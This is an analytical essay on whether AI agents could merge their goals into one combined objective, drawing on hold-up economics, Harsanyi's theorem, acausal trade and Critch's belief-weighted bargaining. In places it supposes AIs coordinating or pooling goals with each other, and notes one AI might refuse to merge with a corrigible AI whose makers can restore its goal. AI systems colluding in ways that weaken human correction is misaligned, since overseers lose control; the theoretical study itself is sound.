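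A treaty is harder to distinguish from a merger when AIs can read each other's code. Dai conjectured that reading code and merging make the same cooperation possible. He argued that AIs that knew each other's code would probably all switch to one decision procedure, and that one could regard the machines running it as a single machine in several places. But his conjecture is about which agreements AIs can enforce. Two AIs might both run a procedure that divides the metals 60-40 while each still wants all of them.

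AI agents merge their objectives when they replace their separate objectives with a combined one. A thousand copies of one AI working for one company have not merged in this sense, because they had the same objective from the start and no one had to combine different objectives or agree on weights. The same is true of the parts of a single system. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, distinguishes an AI made of modules that developers train together from a collective of many AIs. The members of the collective are not trained on a single central objective, and cooperation between them emerges during training or use. They might cooperate very well, but they have not merged if each keeps its own objective.

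Cooperation without contact is harder to distinguish from a merger. Alexander imagines two people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma in different rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can work out which deal the other would accept and keep, so both cooperate without exchanging a message. Writers call this acausal trade, though a contributor to *Who's afraid of acausal trades* prefers the term coordination, in which each participant carries out its part of a shared policy.

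Alexander extends this to AIs in separate universes. An AI that wants to protect sentient beings might make paperclips from an uninhabited star in its own universe, and in return an AI that wants paperclips might spare a small civilization in its universe. Each AI keeps its own goal in such a trade, but Alexander thinks it would be more efficient for all of them to adopt the average of their values than to work out every trade. He concludes that every sane superintelligence would join a pact to do this.

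Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of comments on the essay, disputes that conclusion. Two superintelligences might agree on common values and exclude the rest. Some superintelligences might also use a decision theory that gives them no reason to trade with anyone they cannot affect. These are good objections to a universal pact, but they don't rule out smaller pacts. Conversely, a commenter on *Acausal normalcy* asks why distant civilizations would follow shared norms if they could merge their utility functions instead, without claiming to know which is more likely.

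If two distant AIs do adopt the same combined function, each wants what a merged agent would want. Unlike the AIs in Dai's proposal, though, neither inspects the other or hands over any assets, and each relies on the other based only on a prediction. They also have no shared project in which one could invest and the other could then withhold its help, so hold-up in the ordinary sense does not arise.

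Engineers also use "merging" to mean combining two neural networks by averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This can work well if both networks started from the same trained model, but it does not average what the networks do. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. With parameters 4 and 1, it turns x into 4x, as does a network with parameters 1 and 4. Averaging the two gives parameters 2.5 and 2.5, which turn x into 6.25x. The merged network behaves differently from the originals even though they behave identically, so there is no reason to expect that averaging the parameters of two AIs would give the weighted average of their goals.

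### One goal and separate assets

Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI both rewrite themselves to maximize the same 60-40 function. Each keeps its own factories and can withdraw them from the joint project at any time. The AIs still look like two partners who could quarrel, even though they now have the same goal.

The two AIs have merged their objectives, though each keeps its own assets, because both now use their resources to maximize the same function. The thumbtack AI will turn its iron into paperclips without compensation, since that is now the best use of iron under the function they share.

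The agents' goals must be the same in substance. If agents A and B each want to maximize "my own income", their goals are worded the same but differ, because each wants the income for itself. The two AIs meet this requirement because their function counts paperclips and thumbtacks wherever they are and whoever makes them.

An AI's power to leave could mean two things. It could let the AI take its factories elsewhere while keeping the 60-40 goal. The AI would then leave only when doing so produces more of what both AIs want, so the other would not object. Or leaving could mean going back to the old goal. An AI with the 60-40 goal would normally refuse to do that, because it would then use the factories in a way it now considers worse. The power to leave therefore does little harm as long as the AI itself holds it and has really changed its goal.

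The power to restore an AI's original goal matters much more if someone other than the AI holds it. Suppose the humans who built the paperclip AI can restore its original goal whenever they like. The thumbtack AI then has to consider what those humans want, because the combined function governs the paperclip factories only while they allow it. This makes the merger closer to a treaty that the humans can cancel. Dai's corrigible AI is an example, which helps explain why another AI might refuse to merge with it.

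Some people use "value handshake" more loosely, to describe powerful AIs that share a few basic values and would unite against any of them that broke with the rest. The Minds that run the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are an example. They have not merged under the definition used here, because each Mind may still have projects that the others do not share.

Two AIs that share a goal may still fail to cooperate if they disagree about how likely a project is to succeed. Suppose a new factory needs both A and B, costs 5 and brings in 10 if it works, all measured by their common function. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of working, A expects a net gain of 3. If B puts the chance at 40 percent, B expects a loss of 1 and won't take part.

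Sharing evidence will help if the two AIs disagree because one knows something the other does not. It may not help if they started from different priors, so the combined priors in Dai's definition matter. With equal weights, the combined probability is 60 percent, the expected net gain is 1, and the factory goes ahead. The two AIs with separate factories therefore count as merged if they share the function and the prior, and if no outsider can restore their old goals.

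## Whether a single objective removes hold-up

The argument for merging is that it removes one of the conditions for hold-up, which needs a relationship-specific investment, an incomplete contract and two claimants with different objectives. A full merger leaves one objective and nobody else to take part of the return. With nothing to bargain over, the merged agent chooses its investment by the total return. In the example with one investor, it invests 4 for a surplus of 16, whereas a separate A would invest 2 for a surplus of 12. It also saves whatever A and B would have spent on bargaining.

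The argument is sound for a full merger between A and B, but it depends on what "full" means and applies only to dealings between the two.

### What hold-up requires

Removing any one of the three ingredients from the example prevents the loss. If A could earn 8x with some other partner, B could not charge A for its cooperation. If a contract could describe that cooperation and a court could enforce the contract, A could pay B a fee in advance and keep the return. If B wanted exactly what A wants, B would gain nothing by withholding cooperation, because that would destroy a return it values as much as A does.

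Hold-up requires that the partner wants the money for itself, which economists usually assume without saying so. Che and Sákovics, for example, say that hold-up is particularly hard to overcome when investments are unverifiable and relationship-specific, but they take this motive for granted.

Grossman and Hart come closer to stating it. In their model each manager's benefit is private, such as perquisites or an easier job, so no contract can transfer it to the other manager. They remark that a contract that could do so would remove all conflicts of interest, and it would no longer matter who owned the assets. Merging objectives has the same effect as that contract would have.

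The three ingredients make hold-up possible but not certain, since patient partners who invest gradually can sometimes avoid underinvestment. Che and Sákovics's *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* attributes the remaining losses to cases where a party would do better to stay out, rather than to the sharing of the surplus itself. Suppose an all-or-nothing project costs A 20 and returns 32 with B's help. If they split the return equally, A gets 16 and so stays out, and the pair forgoes a gain of 12. A merged agent would weigh the full 32 against the cost of 20 and go ahead.

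### Merging ownership and merging interests

A merged agent has only one set of interests, while a company that has bought its supplier still has a second set to deal with. The example with two investors illustrates this. A invests x and B invests y, and each investment returns 8 per unit. For each investment, the table gives the reward that the decision-maker expects from investing one more unit.

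| Arrangement | Reward for one more unit of x | Reward for one more unit of y | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owns its own assets | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| A owns everything | 8 | 4 | 28 |
| B owns everything | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| A and B merge their objectives | 8 | 8 | 32 |

Under every ownership pattern here, the two rewards add up to 12. Selling assets only moves part of the reward from one investor to the other, so protecting A from hold-up exposes B to it. The merged agent counts the full 8 for each investment, chooses 4 for each, and reaches the ideal surplus of 32. An owner sometimes overinvests to improve its position in case talks fail, but the merged agent has no reason to, because it doesn't bargain with anyone.

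Merging objectives can be only slightly better than transferring ownership. When B's investment yields only 2 per unit, the total is 16.75 out of a possible 17 if A owns everything. Two AIs would therefore gain only 0.25 by merging instead of selling the assets, which would hardly justify a difficult merger.

Grossman and Hart assume that the two firms need separate managers whoever owns them. They mention other economists who thought integration useful because it replaces two managers with one, and they treat this as a special case in which one manager has enough spare capacity to run both firms. It is then best for that manager to own everything. A merger of AIs resembles this special case more than it resembles an ordinary takeover. But in the special case the second manager's benefit is close to zero and can be ignored, whereas the merged AI still gives weight to the second AI's objective.

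### Outside options that no longer matter

If A and B build a joint successor and shut down, neither remains to have an outside option. If they instead share a goal but keep their own factories, each can still withdraw but gains nothing by threatening to.

Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, analyzes how spouses divide a fixed amount. He assumes only that they never settle on a division if both would prefer another. If each spouse cares only about their own consumption, any division is possible, depending on what each would get without a deal. If they care about each other, the range of possible divisions narrows.

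Suppose two parties, A and B, have 16 to divide. A would most like to keep 12, and B would most like A to have 6. Both would rather A have 12 than 14, and 6 rather than 3, so they can disagree only about divisions that give A between 6 and 12. If both would most like A to have 9, they have nothing to disagree about, and it makes no difference what either would get alone.

Pollak calls this case "super altruism" and points out that it requires an exact degree of altruism. If the spouses care about each other even more, so that A would keep only 6 and B would give A 12, they disagree again, with each urging the other to take more. Under super altruism, bargaining ends because the spouses' rankings coincide, which goodwill alone does not guarantee. Two AIs that meant to adopt the same function but ended up with slightly different versions could still have a little to bargain over.

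### How the merged agent measures the total

The merged agent measures its total return by the combined function, so the total depends on the weights. But the weights don't affect investment if both original goals draw on one pool of money, because the agent first makes the pool as large as it can and then decides how to spend it.

The weights on the goals do matter if an investment uses up something that only one goal values. Suppose the cost, x², falls entirely on A's original goal, while the return, 8x, can serve either goal. With a weight of 0.4 on A's goal and 0.6 on B's, the merged agent devotes the whole return to B's goal. It invests until the weighted marginal return, 0.6 × 8, equals the weighted marginal cost, 0.4 × 2x, which happens at x = 6. The unweighted return is then 48 and the cost is 36, for a net gain of 12, the same as under hold-up.

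Nobody has held up the merged agent, and it has done exactly what its objective function requires. But "investment is chosen for its total return" means the unweighted total of 16 only when the weights are equal or when costs and returns can move freely between the two goals.

### Agents that merge only part of the way

Suppose now that A adopts B's goal only in part, giving B's payoff a weight of k, and that they still split the return equally. A receives 4x and counts B's 4x at a rate of k, so it maximizes 4x + 4kx − x². An extra unit of investment is now worth 4(1 + k) to A and costs 2x, so A invests

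x = 2(1 + k).

| Weight on B's payoff (k) | A invests | Surplus | A nets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The loss compared with the ideal is 4(1 − k)², so a weight of k = 1/2 recovers three quarters of the loss at k = 0. It recovers this much because the first units of extra investment add the most net value, while the last ones before x = 4 add almost no net value.

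A's own income falls with each row of the table. A is content by its new objective but has lost 4 by its old one, so it would want something in return before changing objectives. At k = 1, A behaves just like the naive investor who expected to keep the whole return, except that the naive investor is disappointed afterwards.

The formula assumes that the split stays equal, which is a strong assumption when only A cares about the other side. Grossman and Hart's equal split comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, each measured by that party's own objective.

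Suppose k is 0.5, B is still selfish, and the parties have a return of 16 to divide. With an equal split, B gains 8 and A counts a gain of 12, its own 8 plus half of B's, so the product is 96. If B takes all 16, A still counts half of that, or 8, as a gain, and the product is 128. No other division gives a higher product, so B now gets everything under the rule.

A foresees this when it invests. Half of the whole return is 4x, which is what a selfish A would expect from an equal split, so A again invests 2 and the surplus returns to 12. A loses 4 and B gains 16. A's concern for B has only given A a worse price.

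Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruism often makes people exploitable, and that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayal. In the example, A would find it hard to refuse even a very bad offer, since by refusing it would also lose half of whatever B lost.

If B also gives A's payoff a weight of one half, an equal split of 16 gives each agent a gain of 12, for a product of 144, the highest possible. The split therefore stays equal, and A invests 3. So the formula fits two agents that adopt equal parts of each other's goals much better than it fits one agent that cares about a selfish partner. Only at k = 1 does A's investment not depend on the split, because A then counts every unit of the return in full and invests 4 even if B takes everything.

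Some evidence suggests that partly shared interests help people facing hold-up. According to *Does Group Identity Prevent Inefficient Investment in Outside Option?* (2024), Morita and Servátka found in experiments published in 2013 that group identity, the sense of belonging to the same group as one's partner, can reduce the underinvestment that hold-up causes. This result fits the formula but does not test it. People who feel that they belong together may invest more because they expect fairer treatment, without giving their partner's income any particular weight.

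### How hold-up can return after a merger

Dai's proposal requires B to hand everything over. If B instead keeps running with its old goal and a skill that the merged agent needs, it can demand something in return for that skill, much as the Fisher brothers did.

Grossman and Hart rule this out by assumption. In their model, carrying out an owner's decisions takes no special skill, and enough subordinates could do it that none can bargain over terms. AIs might meet this condition more easily than car companies do, because a successor might copy an AI's skills. It is less clear that a successor could always copy the skills without the goals.

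How much harm a surviving B does depends on what it wants. Suppose the merged agent invests x and has to split the return of 8x equally with B. If B spends its half on something to which the combined function gives no weight, the merged agent counts only 4x and invests 2, just as A did on its own. If B instead pursues only the goals in its original utility function, and the combined function weights them equally with A's goal, the merged agent loses nothing when B takes half, so it invests 4.

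In that case B's demand causes no underinvestment, but it still changes who benefits. The combined function already gives B's goal its agreed weight, and B then uses its skill to collect more. If A had foreseen this, it would have refused to merge on those terms.

The possibility of secession also restores the outside option. If the people who built B can restore its old goal and take its factories out of the merger, they can demand a payment not to do so. The threat is strongest when the merged agent has just spent heavily on something that needs those factories. A merged agent that expects such threats has reason to spend less on anything that depends on B's factories and to prefer equipment it could use without them, much as the power plant owner in Hart's example builds equally far from several mines.

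Hold-up can also return if the combined objective leaves some decisions open. A complete utility function would have no such gaps, but the paperclip and thumbtack AIs may have left their goals vague, for example by not specifying whether a plastic clip counts as a paperclip.

If the merged agent settles that question itself, even badly, nobody can hold it up. If it has to ask the paperclip AI's makers, they have a residual control right much like an owner's. Once the merged agent has built a factory for plastic clips, they can demand payment for saying yes. The gap that was in the contract is then in the definition of the goal. Dai himself doubted that every goal can be expressed as a utility function, and if he is right, such gaps are more likely.

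### Outsiders and committed demands

Merging does not prevent hold-up by anyone who stays outside. If the merged agent's return of 8x depends on a third agent, C, cooperating, and the two split that return equally, the merged agent invests 2 and the surplus is 12. If merging stopped with two groups left, as Dai thought it might, each would be an outsider to the other, and they would have far more at stake than A and B did.

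A merger can also make hold-up worse for an outsider. If the two publishers in the printing-press example merged, the amount the press's owner could lose would rise from $2,000 to $3,000 a day. An owner who expected this would have less reason to install the press.

Committed demands work on a merged agent as they did on A. A merged agent that has invested 4, at a cost of 16, may face a C that has committed to taking 31 of the 32. If the agent considers only future consequences, it accepts the remaining 1 and loses 15 overall.

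Combining two utility functions changes how an agent ranks outcomes, but not its decision procedure, the method by which it gets from that ranking to a choice. An agent gives in to C because of its decision procedure. A and B could program a joint successor to refuse lopsided offers, but either of them could have adopted that policy without merging, so the protection doesn't come from the merger.

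Pollak's result does not help here either. He observes that the outcome of bargaining can depend on whether a spouse may demand a large transfer in advance and commit to accepting no less. He avoids this question by assuming that the spouses always reach an efficient deal. An efficient deal can still be very bad for one side.

Dai's comparison between AIs and corporations therefore holds only in part. Buying a supplier and merging with another AI both end the bargaining between two owners over their physical assets, and neither protects the combined business from outsiders. But ownership works by changing what each side can fall back on, so it can protect one investor only by exposing the other. A full merger protects both investments because nobody inside it gains from another's loss. Economists' findings about when one firm should own another are therefore a poor guide to when two AIs should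 merge.

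## Which combined objective both agents would accept

Before two AIs can merge, they have to agree on the function that the merged agent will maximize. Dai proposed a weighted average of their utility functions and took that form for granted. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) had already given a reason for it in a theorem about how a society should rank its options. The theorem narrows the choice to weighted sums, but two AIs could accept the theorem and still find no weighted sum that suits them both.

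### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three assumptions. The first two are that each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the group does too. The third is a Pareto condition, which says that if every individual considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher if anyone prefers it. It follows that the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

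For two AIs, the merged agent is the group, so it must maximize a·U_A + b·U_B for some positive a and b. Dividing by a + b doesn't change its choices and gives Dai's formula, with w = a/(a + b). Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a weaker condition, that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Under this condition, the result is still a weighted sum plus a constant, but the weights can be zero or negative.

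If A and B are both indifferent between two lotteries, the merged agent must be too, so its valuation can depend only on the expected utilities that a lottery gives A and B. Because the merged agent maximizes expected utility, it must value a coin toss between two lotteries at the average of their values, and a mixture with other odds at the matching weighted average. Only a linear function of the two expected utilities does this for every mixture. Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, but other economists have since published correct ones.

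An example shows how other rules fail. Suppose A's favorite outcome gives A a utility of 1 and B nothing, B's favorite does the reverse, and a compromise gives each of them 0.4. To protect whichever side does worse, the AIs might have their successor score each outcome by the lower of the two utilities. The compromise then scores 0.4 and both favorites score 0, so the successor chooses the compromise over a fair coin toss between the favorites, even though the toss would give each side an expected utility of 0.5. If the successor instead calculates each side's expected utility first and then takes the lower one, it chooses the toss. But it then values the toss above both of its possible outcomes, which no expected-utility maximizer does.

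The essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to an AI that would combine everyone's preferences, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI that acts on an idealized version of what humanity wants. The essay argues that even people who dislike adding up utilities should accept it, because any other method could lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. This conclusion depends on the AI maximizing expected utility. Two AIs designing a successor could drop that requirement, and Dai came to think they sometimes would.

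Philosophers have mostly argued about whether Harsanyi's theorem justifies utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that it does not, because the utilities in the theorem describe choices between lotteries and might not measure well-being. Greaves considers this largely a dispute about the meaning of "well-being". Two AIs can ignore the dispute, since each only wants the outcomes that its own utility function ranks highly.

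### Weights and scales

Harsanyi's theorem implies that some weights exist, but any positive pair meets all of its assumptions. For example, a merged agent could give A's goal 99.9 percent of the weight.

The weights also mean nothing until the AIs have fixed the scale of each utility function. If u describes an agent's choices correctly, so do 100u and 0.01u, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking. In the earlier example with iron and brass, which counted thumbtacks one at a time, weights of 60-40 produced 200 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. If the thumbtack AI had reported its utility in pairs of thumbtacks, a unit of brass would have scored 0.6 as a paperclip and 0.4 as a pair of thumbtacks. The merged agent would then have made 300 paperclips and no thumbtacks, although neither AI's preferences had changed.

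Oesterheld discusses how to choose both weights and scales for agents in distant parts of the universe. These agents can't communicate, but they reason alike, which gives them grounds to take each other's goals into account. He argues that they should all maximize the same impartially weighted sum.

Oesterheld argues, in part, that bias toward oneself wastes opportunities. Suppose A and B will each choose between 10 units of utility for itself and 11 for the other. If each counts the other's utility at nine tenths of its own, 11 for the other is worth 9.9, so both keep the 10. If both count the two utilities equally, both give, and each ends up with 11. Oesterheld is moderately confident that every compromise biased in this way wastes something, though he has no formal proof.

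This is a good argument for maximizing the same function, but it doesn't show that the function should weight the two goals equally. If the shared weights are 60-40 in A's favor, A keeps its 10 and B gives A 11, so A ends up with 21 and B with nothing. This result is Pareto efficient, because B could get more only if A got less. But B will not agree to it, because B would have had 10 on its own.

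Oesterheld rejects range normalization, a method meant to put the AIs' utilities on a neutral scale by setting each AI's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1 before adding them, because it can leave one party worse off than having no deal. Suppose one agent cares overwhelmingly about one state of the world that is rarely attainable, while another divides all states into good and bad. A typical decision might raise the first agent's utility by 0.01 or the second's by 0.3. Maximizing the sum then favors the second agent in nearly every decision, so the first does better without a deal.

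He prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain relative to no compromise. Comparing gains still requires a common scale, but a mistake in the scale does less harm here, because it divides the gains wrongly without turning anyone's gain into a loss. It is less clear what "no compromise" should mean, and whether someone who contributes more resources should gain more. Power and threats can influence the weights through the answers to both questions.

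The weights that look fair also depend on when the parties choose them. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each control a distant cake machine but don't yet know whether it makes strawberry or vanilla cake. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each will be able to send itself one unit of cake or send the other 1.2 units. In the table, the two flavors are equally likely, and a unit of cake is worth 2 to the agent who prefers that flavor and 1 to the other.

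| Arrangement | Agent whose favorite flavor comes up | The other agent | Each agent's expectation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weights chosen after they learn the flavor, to benefit both | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights, binding from the start | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Before learning the flavor, both agents do best by committing to equal weights. Once they learn it, one of them gets nothing and wishes it could choose again. A full merger would hold that agent to the agreement, but the table also shows why an AI that already knows the flavor might refuse to merge on terms it would have welcomed before it knew.

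### When an average shares nothing

Suppose A and B have one divisible resource. A gets a share s and B gets 1 − s. If each AI's utility equals its share, the merged agent maximizes

w·s + (1 − w)(1 − s) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)s.

The share s appears only in the last term. If w is above one half, 2w − 1 is positive and increasing s always raises the combined objective, so A gets everything. If w is below one half, B gets everything. Weights of 51-49 therefore give the same split as weights of 99-1.

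The result is different if both utilities are logarithmic, so that each AI cares about proportional increases. The merged agent then maximizes

w·ln s + (1 − w)·ln(1 − s).

Increasing s slightly raises the first term by w/s per unit and lowers the second by (1 − w)/(1 − s) per unit. These rates are equal at the best division, so w(1 − s) = (1 − w)s, which simplifies to s = w. This is a maximum because each term grows more slowly as its share grows. A's share of the resource therefore equals its weight.

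Other utility functions fall in between. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share, the same method gives s = w²/(w² + (1 − w)²).

| Weight on A's goal | A's share, linear utilities | A's share, square-root utilities | A's share, logarithmic utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The unit in which the AIs measure the resource makes no difference in the logarithmic case, since changing it only adds a constant. The scale of the utility function still matters. If B's utility were 2·ln(1 − s), a weight of 0.6 would give A only 43 percent.

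The shape of an AI's utility function describes how it already treats risk, so two AIs can't simply agree to have logarithmic utilities. An AI with linear utility is indifferent between getting half the universe and an even chance of getting all of it or nothing, while an AI with logarithmic utility would refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing.

Weighting two AIs' goals by strength can produce a merged objective that the weaker one rejects. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, both utilities are linear, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. A merged agent that weights their goals 60-40 would give B nothing, so B would rather fight. Both would accept only equal weights, which leave the merged agent indifferent among all divisions. If A is to get 60 percent because it is stronger, the AIs have to specify that share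 separately from the weights.

### Two goals that can't both succeed

In Dai's message of September 2008, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or by each converting half the universe.

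Suppose the merged agent's chance of success is 0.9 if it pursues paperclips and 0.8 if it pursues staples. With weight w on paperclips and 1 − w on staples, it compares 0.9w with 0.8(1 − w), which are equal when w = 8/17. At any higher w it pursues only paperclips, and at any lower w only staples, so the AI whose goal it abandons has no reason to merge.

Both AIs would accept a fair coin toss if their alternative is a ruinous war. The toss gives the paperclip AI a 0.45 chance of success and the staple AI 0.40. At weights of 8/17 and 9/17, the merged agent values the toss at 7.2/17, the same as either goal pursued outright, so it is indifferent among the three. An expected-utility maximizer can never strictly prefer a toss to both of its possible results, because it values the toss at their average.

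Economists know this structure from the example of a parent with two children and one indivisible gift. The parent strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child outright, which violates Harsanyi's axioms. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces the example to Peter Diamond in 1967 and Mark Machina in 1989, and builds on it. The parent wants the toss for fairness, whereas the two AIs want it because neither will join without a real chance of success.

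A small change in the odds would also end the indifference at 8/17. If the merged agent learns that its chance with staples is 0.81, staples score 7.29/17 against 7.2/17 for paperclips, and it drops paperclips altogether. At 0.79, it would drop staples instead.

News of this kind is sometimes harmless, because it can serve as the lottery. Suppose the agent will soon learn whether its chance of success with staples is 0.85 or 0.75, with even odds. It will pursue staples if the chance is 0.85 and paperclips if it is 0.75. Before the news arrives, the paperclip AI has a 0.45 chance of success, the same as with the coin, and the staple AI has a 0.425 chance, which is better than with the coin.

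But the AIs can't choose how likely each piece of news is. Suppose the chance of success with staples will turn out to be 0.81 with probability 0.9, and 0.71 otherwise. The merged agent will then pursue staples nine times in ten, and the paperclip AI's chance of success falls to 0.09. Raising the weight on paperclips slightly, from 0.471 to 0.475, makes the agent pursue them whatever it learns. Unless the two options tie exactly, no weight gives both AIs a reasonable chance.

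Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into an agent that is irrational by the usual standard, and that we shouldn't expect AIs to keep to that standard. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but it only describes what a merged agent must be like if it is rational by that standard and respects unanimous preferences. It doesn't guarantee that both AIs want such an agent.

### Lotteries, fixed shares and tie-breaks

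The AIs could agree on a binding lottery. They build the new agent and hand over their assets to it, and only then does it toss a coin and adopt the winning goal permanently. After that it is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so the departure from standard rationality that Dai noticed ends with the toss. If the AIs tossed the coin before handing over their assets, the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

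A binding lottery protects the winner because later news can't overturn the result. But if staples win and then become nearly impossible to make, the agent will keep trying to make them even though it could still make paperclips. The AIs could write exceptions for such cases, though each exception gives them something more to bargain over.

Fixed shares work better when utilities are linear. The AIs could require the agent to spend 60 percent of the resource on A's goal and 40 percent on B's. But fixed shares fail in Dai's example, where each AI needs at least 60 percent. An even split satisfies neither AI, and any other split satisfies at most one.

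With more than one resource, giving each goal a fixed share of every resource can also lose the gains from merging. In the metals example, giving the paperclip AI's goal 60 percent of both iron and brass is no better than dividing the metals and never trading. Guaranteeing a quantity of output is better. An agent told to make at least 140 thumbtacks and otherwise as many paperclips as possible would use 70 units of brass for thumbtacks and everything else for paperclips. It would make 230 paperclips and 140 thumbtacks, a result that two separate AIs could have reached by trading.

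A weighted sum can also allow that result, but only with a tie-break rule. At a weight of exactly 2/3 on paperclips, the merged agent is indifferent between all uses of the brass, from 200 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks to 300 paperclips and no thumbtacks. The rule could make it choose 230 paperclips and 140 thumbtacks. A tie-break rule could also make Dai's merged agent toss a coin whenever the two goals score equally. But such a rule applies only to exact ties, and a change of one percentage point in the chance of success ends the tie.

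Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests altering the two utility functions slightly, so that the best achievable combinations of utility lie on a curve instead of a straight edge. Each weight then picks out a single combination. A small change does little harm but also gives little protection, because on a nearly straight edge a little new information still moves the agent's choice most of the way from one end to the other.

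### Different beliefs

So far the two AIs have agreed on the probabilities, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes. Disagreement about facts can block a merger even when the AIs agree on the weights. In the earlier factory example, averaging the beliefs allowed the project to go ahead. Dai's second example shows that averaging can also prevent a project from going ahead.

Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils (units of utility) and the best other use of $1 at 2 utils. Each is 90 percent sure of its own guess, and the guesses differ because the AIs started from different priors. Alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils from trying its guess, which is better than 2. A merged agent with the average of their priors would give each guess a probability of 0.45 and expect 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils from trying it, so it would try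 neither. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

The example also requires that each AI count only its own dollar and what its own guess brings in. If both cared equally about the total, each would regard the other's dollar as wasted. Each would expect 2.7 from trying both guesses and 4 from spending both dollars elsewhere, so both would welcome a merged agent that left the safe alone. Different beliefs therefore prevent this merger only when the agents also have different interests.

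### Weights that shift with the evidence

Critch showed how a merged agent can respect both sets of beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and the whole cake 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

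No fixed weights can produce this arrangement. If Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has weight 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the color, the robot gives it all to Alice if r is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it in between.

Critch derives the correct rule by treating the merger as a choice of policy. Before the merged agent sees anything, A and B decide what it will do after each possible observation. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Every such policy maximizes w times A's expected utility plus (1 − w) times B's, each calculated with that side's own beliefs.

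A's expected utility is a sum over everything the agent might observe. Each possible observation o contributes the probability that A gave it, P_A(o), times the utility that A would expect after it. The same is true for B. So once the agent has observed o, it should choose the action that maximizes

w·P_A(o)·(A's expected utility given o) + (1 − w)·P_B(o)·(B's expected utility given o).

The combined objective multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side gave to what happened. In the cake example, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob if the cake looks red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so Alice gets all of it, as the bet requires.

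In another case, the weights start equal, and A gave the observation a probability of 0.9 while B gave it 0.3. Multiplying each agent's weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing both by their total, 0.6, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second observation with the same probabilities would change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Harsanyi's fixed sum is the special case in which A and B have the same beliefs, because they then give every observation the same probability and the weights never change.

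How much this matters to the loser depends on the shape of the utility functions. With linear utilities, the shift from 50-50 to 75-25 gives A the whole resource. With logarithmic utilities, it raises A's share from 50 to 75 percent. If the event had not happened, A would have received 12.5 percent, because A gave that outcome a probability of 0.1 and B gave it 0.7. A therefore expects a share of 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 12.5, or about 69 percent, by its own beliefs. B also expects about 69 percent by its own beliefs, so the arrangement appeals to both even though their beliefs can't both be right.

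Some economists object to counting agreement of this kind. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that individuals are the final authority on their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. This objection is serious for a government that wants to do what is best for its citizens, but it has less force for two AIs deciding whether to merge, because each can only judge the offer by what it believes.

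Critch's rule also solves the problem of the safe. The merged agent would judge each AI's guess by that AI's own beliefs and for that AI's benefit. It would try both guesses, and each AI would expect the same 2.7 as it did alone.

The rule doesn't determine which weights the AIs should start from. Critch notes that ignoring one side completely is also Pareto-optimal. He also assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and has already revised its own to account for them. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, Alice might do better to give up some weight in exchange for his information than to bet against him.

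### Living with a lost bet

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the same result to contracts. Parties with different beliefs who look for the best contract will tend to write one that settles bets between them. Such a contract can attract both sides at the start, but Critch and Russell add the condition that both must remain willing to honor it after the bets are settled.

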